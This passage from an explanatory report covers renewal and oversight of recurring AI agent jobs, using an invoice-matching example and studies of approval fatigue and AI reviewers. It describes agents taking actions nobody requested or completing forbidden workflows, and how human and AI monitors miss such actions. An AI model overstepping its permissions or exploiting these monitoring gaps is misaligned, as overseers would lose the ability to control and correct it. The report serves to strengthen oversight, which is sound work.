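The benefit can also fade. When a Toronto children's hospital introduced a 72-hour stop for two powerful antibiotics, the share of courses that ran longer fell from 44 to 38 percent. In *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*, Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that the reduction did not last over the following six years. They judged about nine in ten of the later long courses appropriate, so there may have been little left for the stop orders to prevent.

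Hospitals can reduce the harm by checking orders that have just expired. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020) describes a program in which pharmacists at three hospitals reviewed each expired antibiotic order and contacted the clinician if the stop looked accidental. They contacted clinicians 401 times in 13 months, and the clinicians reordered the drug in 295 cases. For the most serious infections, clinicians reordered it 88 percent of the time. The hospitals also encouraged clinicians to use an existing 90-day limit for long-term drugs.

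Missed doses of one common preventive drug fell from 8.4 to 6.2 percent. Some of those missed doses were probably deliberate, and the study had no control group. But each contact took a pharmacist only five to ten minutes. A finance department could copy this by having someone check, the morning after a job expires, whether anyone meant it to stop.

### When nobody answers

A renewal request can go unanswered because the owner no longer wants the job to run, has left the organization, or is on vacation. The system has to act before anyone knows which reason applies.

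| If nobody answers | What happens to the invoice job | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job stops | Invoices wait in the mailbox until staff process them | A job without an owner ends | The company pays suppliers late |
| The job continues | The agent prepares payments as before | Nothing interrupts the work | A stale approval can last indefinitely |
| The job continues with less authority | The agent lists the matches it finds but creates no drafts | Staff keep part of the benefit, and the risk is smaller | Someone has to design and test the reduced version |

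/loop tasks, bank connections and antibiotics under automatic stop orders all stop when they expire. The Consumer Panel's extra reminders would have let access continue between renewals. Medicine also has a partial arrangement. At the hospital in *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, clinicians could start certain restricted drugs on a provisional order, usually meant to last less than a day, and specialists had to order any continuation.

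The best default depends on whether a missing renewal usually means that the work is no longer needed or that someone forgot to renew it. *Stop in Time* describes a policy that ended newborns' antibiotics without alerting the doctor. Exposure to the drugs fell and adverse events did not increase, but the policy depended on infection being uncommon in the first days of life, so most of the babies didn't need further treatment. In contrast, nearly three-quarters of the expired orders that Dutcher's pharmacists flagged did need to continue.

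The owner can roughly compare the cost of stopping a job with the cost of letting it run when a request goes unanswered. Suppose three out of four unanswered requests concern jobs that should continue. Stopping is then the cheaper default only if a week of running an unwanted or faulty job costs more than three times as much as a week without a good one. If the invoice job stopped, staff would have to process about 70 payments a week by hand. At five minutes each, that would take roughly six hours and cost perhaps $240. Stopping would therefore make sense if a week of unwanted or faulty runs cost more than $720, which is far above the $50 in the earlier example.

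Based on those figures, the job should continue, but they leave out the rare large loss, and a job without an owner could lose money for years. Letting the job run with reduced authority after a lapse deals with both problems. It can also allow more frequent reviews by making lapses less expensive. If one renewal in ten lapses by accident and each lapse costs $500, lapses add an average of $50 to the $100 cost of each review, and the best interval between reviews grows from ten weeks to more than 12.

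For the invoice job, the renewal request could go to both the owner and the colleague two weeks before the approval expires, so that one person's vacation or departure doesn't leave it unread. If neither renews, the accounting system stops accepting drafts from the agent, but the agent keeps matching invoices and leaves a list. The colleague would notice the next morning, when she found the list instead of drafts. After two more weeks without a decision, the schedule switches off and the company closes the agent's accounts.

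## Whether a repeated approval gets real scrutiny

Suppose the owner of the invoice job gets a request on a busy Thursday to renew "Nightly invoice matching" for another 13 weeks. She presses Yes and goes back to work. The company's records now show a review and a new approval date, but she hasn't looked at any invoices. If the purchasing system has begun creating orders from invoices, it can keep doing so until at least the next request.

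An approver's click shows only that someone pressed a button. To make an informed decision, the approver needs evidence of how the job runs now, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, and some choice besides renewing or stopping. An independent review requires someone who didn't build the job and doesn't gain from it to check records that neither the owner nor the agent wrote. All three can look identical in a log. Asking for approval again is justified only if it leads to at least an informed decision, because a click alone adds nothing to the job's limits.

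### What users of AI agents approve

Most of the evidence on human approval of AI agents comes from permission prompts for single actions, which arrive far more often than renewals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these prompts. The usual explanation is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who answer many prompts "stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

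A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, though. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and if only three in 100 should be refused, perfectly attentive users would also approve 97 percent. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert one that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people scrutinize repeated approvals by showing 1,053 paid testers a prompt whose text had been changed, partway through a coding session, to a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a study environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve most such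 commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems. Still, a plan gives people something to read and argue with. A renewal request is more like a plan than a request to approve a single command, because it comes rarely and concerns the whole job. That is some reason to hope that an owner would do better than the testers.

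Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes Anthropic usage data in which experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate move from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That may work well when the user is at a desk, but nobody is watching the invoice job at nine in the evening. An owner who approves a recurring job out of the same habit loses the interruptions that made up for the quick approval.

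### What people catch in experiments

Three other experiments measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes or overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day that included actions nobody had requested, such as reading bank transactions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people worked on six small programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned faulty code.

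| Experiment | Participants | What they should have caught | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew at least basic Python | A hidden defect in code that passed the supplied checks | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers who saw a plain approval prompt | An action that broke the user's restriction | Six requests in 12 | 45% |
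| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry, asked about every action | An action that nobody had requested | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did by far the worst where the bad request was rarest. Stale approvals are also rare, since most of the renewal requests an owner sees will concern jobs that still work. The 60 percent in Yan's simulated day is therefore probably too optimistic for her.

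People also judge their own reviews badly. In the programming experiment, when participants submitted code with a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative than asking how confident they felt, at least when comparing tasks done by the same person.

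Participants looked harder after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one that had openly failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contains only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If something similar happens in offices, the owner will examine the invoice job closely in the week after a duplicate payment and much less closely at the next quarterly renewal.

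Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each on an agent that uses a web browser. Their redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. But it didn't meaningfully change how often they judged the agent's answers correctly, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

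### Managers who confirm permissions in bulk

Companies were asking people to renew permissions long before they used AI agents. In an access review, a manager receives a list of staff and their permissions and confirms or revokes each one. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) observe that managers revoke very little, although organizations tend to grant more access than people need. The researchers blame the reviews' poor usability, and interviewed ten experts to find design changes that might get managers to look more closely.

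Practitioners describe the same problem more bluntly. A column in SecurityWeek compares the task to checking ticket stubs at every seat in a theater during the film, and describes managers who approve access for everyone to get it over with. The reviews finish on time, which may satisfy an auditor. This is opinion rather than measurement, but the incentive is plausible, since revoking a permission can bring a complaint the next morning, while confirming an unnecessary one usually has no immediate consequence.

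ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* suggests using the results to decide how often to review. If reviewers remove many permissions, the company should review more often, and if they remove few, less often. This could backfire, because the share removed depends on the reviewers as well as on the permissions:

share removed = share that should go × probability that the reviewer notices

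If managers remove 2 percent of permissions, it could mean that 2 percent were unnecessary and they found them all, or that 20 percent were unnecessary and they found one in ten. Under ISACA's rule, the company would review less often in either case. Likewise, four uneventful renewals of the invoice job would not show that the owner could safely skip the fifth, unless somebody had measured what share of problems she notices.

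### How weak reviews lengthen the delay

The earlier calculation of how often to review the invoice job assumed that every review finds a stale approval. Suppose instead that each review finds it with probability d. If T is the time between reviews, the first review comes T/2 after the change on average, and each miss adds another T. It takes 1/d reviews on average to catch the problem, so 1/d − 1 of them are misses:

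average delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

At d = 0.5 the delay is 1.5T, which is the tripling mentioned earlier. With reviews of the invoice job every ten weeks, the formula gives these figures:

| Probability that a review catches the problem | Average delay | Runs under a stale approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 weeks | 25 |
| 75% | 8 weeks | 42 |
| 50% | 15 weeks | 75 |
| 25% | 35 weeks | 175 |
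| 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers | 69 weeks | 343 |

Even these delays hold only if each review gives the owner a fresh chance to notice the purchasing department's new setting. If the request never mentions how purchase orders are created, she will miss the setting however often she reviews the job.

With the same costs as before, a d of 0.5 would shorten the best interval from ten weeks to about six, but only if d stays at 0.5 when requests come more often. Suppose the owner halves the interval from ten weeks to five, and her detection rate d falls from 0.5 to below 0.29 as a result. Stale approvals would then last longer than before, even though she does twice as much work.

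She could instead spend the same extra hours making each review twice as long. Reviews every five weeks that each catch half of the problems (d = 0.5) give an average delay of 7.5 weeks. Reviews every ten weeks give a shorter average delay if the longer review catches more than 80 percent of problems.

More frequent requests could lower d. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until reviewing becomes a reflex, which fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. Each review is also less likely to cover a new problem. If every other check misses two changes a year, a new one appears in about one in three ten-week periods, but in only about one in 26 weeks. A weekly reviewer would come to expect to find nothing. She would also have only five new runs to examine each time, and might never see a month-end.

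Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of fatigue on a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Of the dangerous actions, 42 percent got through when the reviewer saw 64 percent of all actions, and 57 percent got through when the reviewer saw every action. The result follows from the assumption that people tire, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has yet fitted a fatigue curve like this one to real reviewers.

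A drawback of giving all of an owner's jobs the same review date is that ten requests in one afternoon might exhaust her, while a single quarterly request won't. If she does use a single date, she should at least start with the job that can prepare payments.

### Fewer and better-grouped requests

If people have limited attention, it makes sense to ask them for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The difficulty is asking less often without giving the agent blanket permission.

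*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It describes each request by where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action has. The user approves a range of requests instead of choosing between "allow once" and "always allow". Later requests inside the range go ahead, and ConLeash asks the user about any request outside it. For example, the owner of the invoice job might let the agent read this year's purchase orders, and the agent would need new approval to open older ones.

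On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, ConLeash let 98.3 percent of harmless requests through without asking the user and caught 99.4 percent of requests that went too far. In Li and colleagues' study of 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts, and participants granted limited standing permissions in ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones with ordinary prompts. The study is good evidence that people will choose narrower permissions when a product offers them, but it doesn't establish that they refuse more of the harmful requests that still reach them.

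Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that people scrutinize repeated approvals. One group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40 percent of the actions nobody had requested, compared with 60 percent among people who answered every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Some of the most cautious decisions were "never" rules, which blocked actions without a prompt, and the 40 percent includes those blocked actions.

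Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected by them. Yan didn't test that explanation. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Participants felt equally in control in every group. The owner of the invoice job could make the same mistake if she treats the $2,000 ceiling as a reason not to look at the drafts below it.

### A second AI as reviewer

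Codex now has an AI reviewer much like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with such a reviewer than when a person approves each request. The reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews.

Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89 percent, and did not get worse during long sessions. Human testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent, so adding a tired person to the AI reviewer would have made almost no difference.

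But the AI reviewer also changes. In April 2026, OpenAI's ran on GPT-5.4. In early August, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had just released a new version of the reviewer, and at the end of that month OpenAI retired GPT-5.4 from Codex. A new version may miss things that the old one caught. After Anthropic strengthened its own reviewer with help from the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer caught about half of the test attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. An owner who relies on an AI reviewer should therefore treat a new version like any other change to a safeguard, and test it on saved examples of actions it ought to stop.

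An AI reviewer also considers less than the owner does, judging only whether an action is dangerous or goes against the user's instructions. The agent's $1,640 payment for paper that no person ordered follows the instructions and matches an order, so the reviewer would have little reason to object. It can't decide whether the company still wants the job, either.

A person who sees only the doubtful cases may still approve actions that nobody requested. In another group in Yan's experiment, an AI model first screened the 18 actions. It passed eight and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that nobody had requested. Participants approved 46 percent of those seven.

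### What the owner should see

The best evidence about what to put in an approval request comes from Hossain and colleagues, one of whose examples happens to involve supplier invoices. A user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the individual invoice rows. Four groups of 20 people judged such requests with different amounts of information:

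| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined in one statement of the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

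Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Organizing the same facts better may have helped too, but with 20 people per group the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 requests whether or not the facts were better organized.

The software took these facts from its own record of what the agent did, rather than from the agent's account. The facts in a renewal request should also come from such a record.

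Nobody has run a comparable test on renewals of a recurring job. The contents below are therefore partly extrapolated from this experiment and partly inferred from the ways the job can go wrong.

| Part of the request | What it would contain for the invoice job | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons for the last approval | The owner's own words, such as "a person releases every payment" | Tested on single actions, as part of a package |
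| Changes since then | New model, edited instructions, rewritten tools, different release settings, with any test results | Inference; the experiment showed earlier steps in one task, not changes over months |
| A sample of runs | Ten invoices chosen at random, plus odd ones: a month-end, a new supplier, the night with the most drafts | Inference from sampling theory |
| Effects the job produced | Drafts by number and total value, rejected drafts, invoices left for staff, all week by week | Tested only for the effect of one pending action |
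| Permissions the agent never used | The calendar connector, with no calls in 65 runs | Inference |
| Choices other than yes and no | Lower the ceiling to $500, remove a tool, renew for four weeks only | People choose narrower permissions when they can; the effect on safety is untested |

The weekly figures can reveal a change that a total hides. Suppose the purchasing department's new setting took effect six weeks into a 13-week period, and the share of invoices the agent left for staff fell from four in 18, or 22 percent, to about 1 percent. Over the whole period the share would be about 11 percent, which looks unremarkable. The owner would see the drop in the weekly figures and might ask why it happened.

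If four in 18 drafts now rest on orders that the purchasing system copied from invoices, the random sample of ten drafts from the later weeks has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. But to notice the problem, she would have to open the order and ask who placed it. She is more likely to do so if she works from the invoice before seeing what the agent did, as in the monthly check suggested earlier. That is also an inference, but she would at least not start from the kind of reasonable-looking process that misled participants in the browser studies.

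Runs picked for being unusual need separate treatment from runs picked at random. The unusual runs are good places to look for trouble, but they can't be used to estimate how often the job goes wrong.

The company could also measure d directly by adding a few old invoices with known mistakes to the sample, without making any real payments on them. If the owner misses half of the mistakes, the company knows roughly how much to trust a renewal in which she finds none. It should tell her afterward which ones she missed. In the programming experiment, detection of hidden defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants saw how their earlier code had performed, though practice may explain part of the gain.

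Unused permissions are the easiest item to act on, because the owner can remove one without judging the agent's behavior. If the agent hasn't opened the calendar in 65 nights, disconnecting the calendar does little harm, and she can restore access if a rare task needs it. Removing access also reduces the worst damage the agent could do, even if she overlooks everything else on the page.

### Who should decide

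Reviewers' knowledge of the work seems to matter more than their familiarity with AI. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result supports having somebody who understands invoices review the invoice job.

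The job's owner would normally be the one to renew the approval. She knows the suppliers and why she approved the job, but she also built it, and it saves her department several hours a week, so she has reasons to conclude that it still works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. The colleague who releases the payments has a different conflict, because in reviewing the job she would partly be reviewing her own checks.

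The administrator of the accounting system can confirm facts that the owner can't easily see, such as which tools the agent's account can reach and whether the $2,000 ceiling still works. But the administrator can't tell whether anybody ordered the paper, and shouldn't have to vouch for the whole job.

How much an independent reviewer adds depends on whether they miss the same problems as the owner. If each catches half of all problems and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three-quarters, and with reviews every ten weeks the average delay in catching a problem falls from 15 weeks to about eight. If both read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same things, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's signature may hardly read the summary. The independent reviewer should therefore start from the original invoices and reach a conclusion before hearing the owner's.

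A second reviewer for every renewal would be excessive for a job that prepares small payments. A sensible but untested division is for the owner to decide ordinary renewals on facts the administrator has confirmed. An independent person would join her when the job is to gain new powers or lose a safeguard, and perhaps at one renewal a year. For the invoice job, that person could come from the purchasing department, whose staff know which orders were placed.
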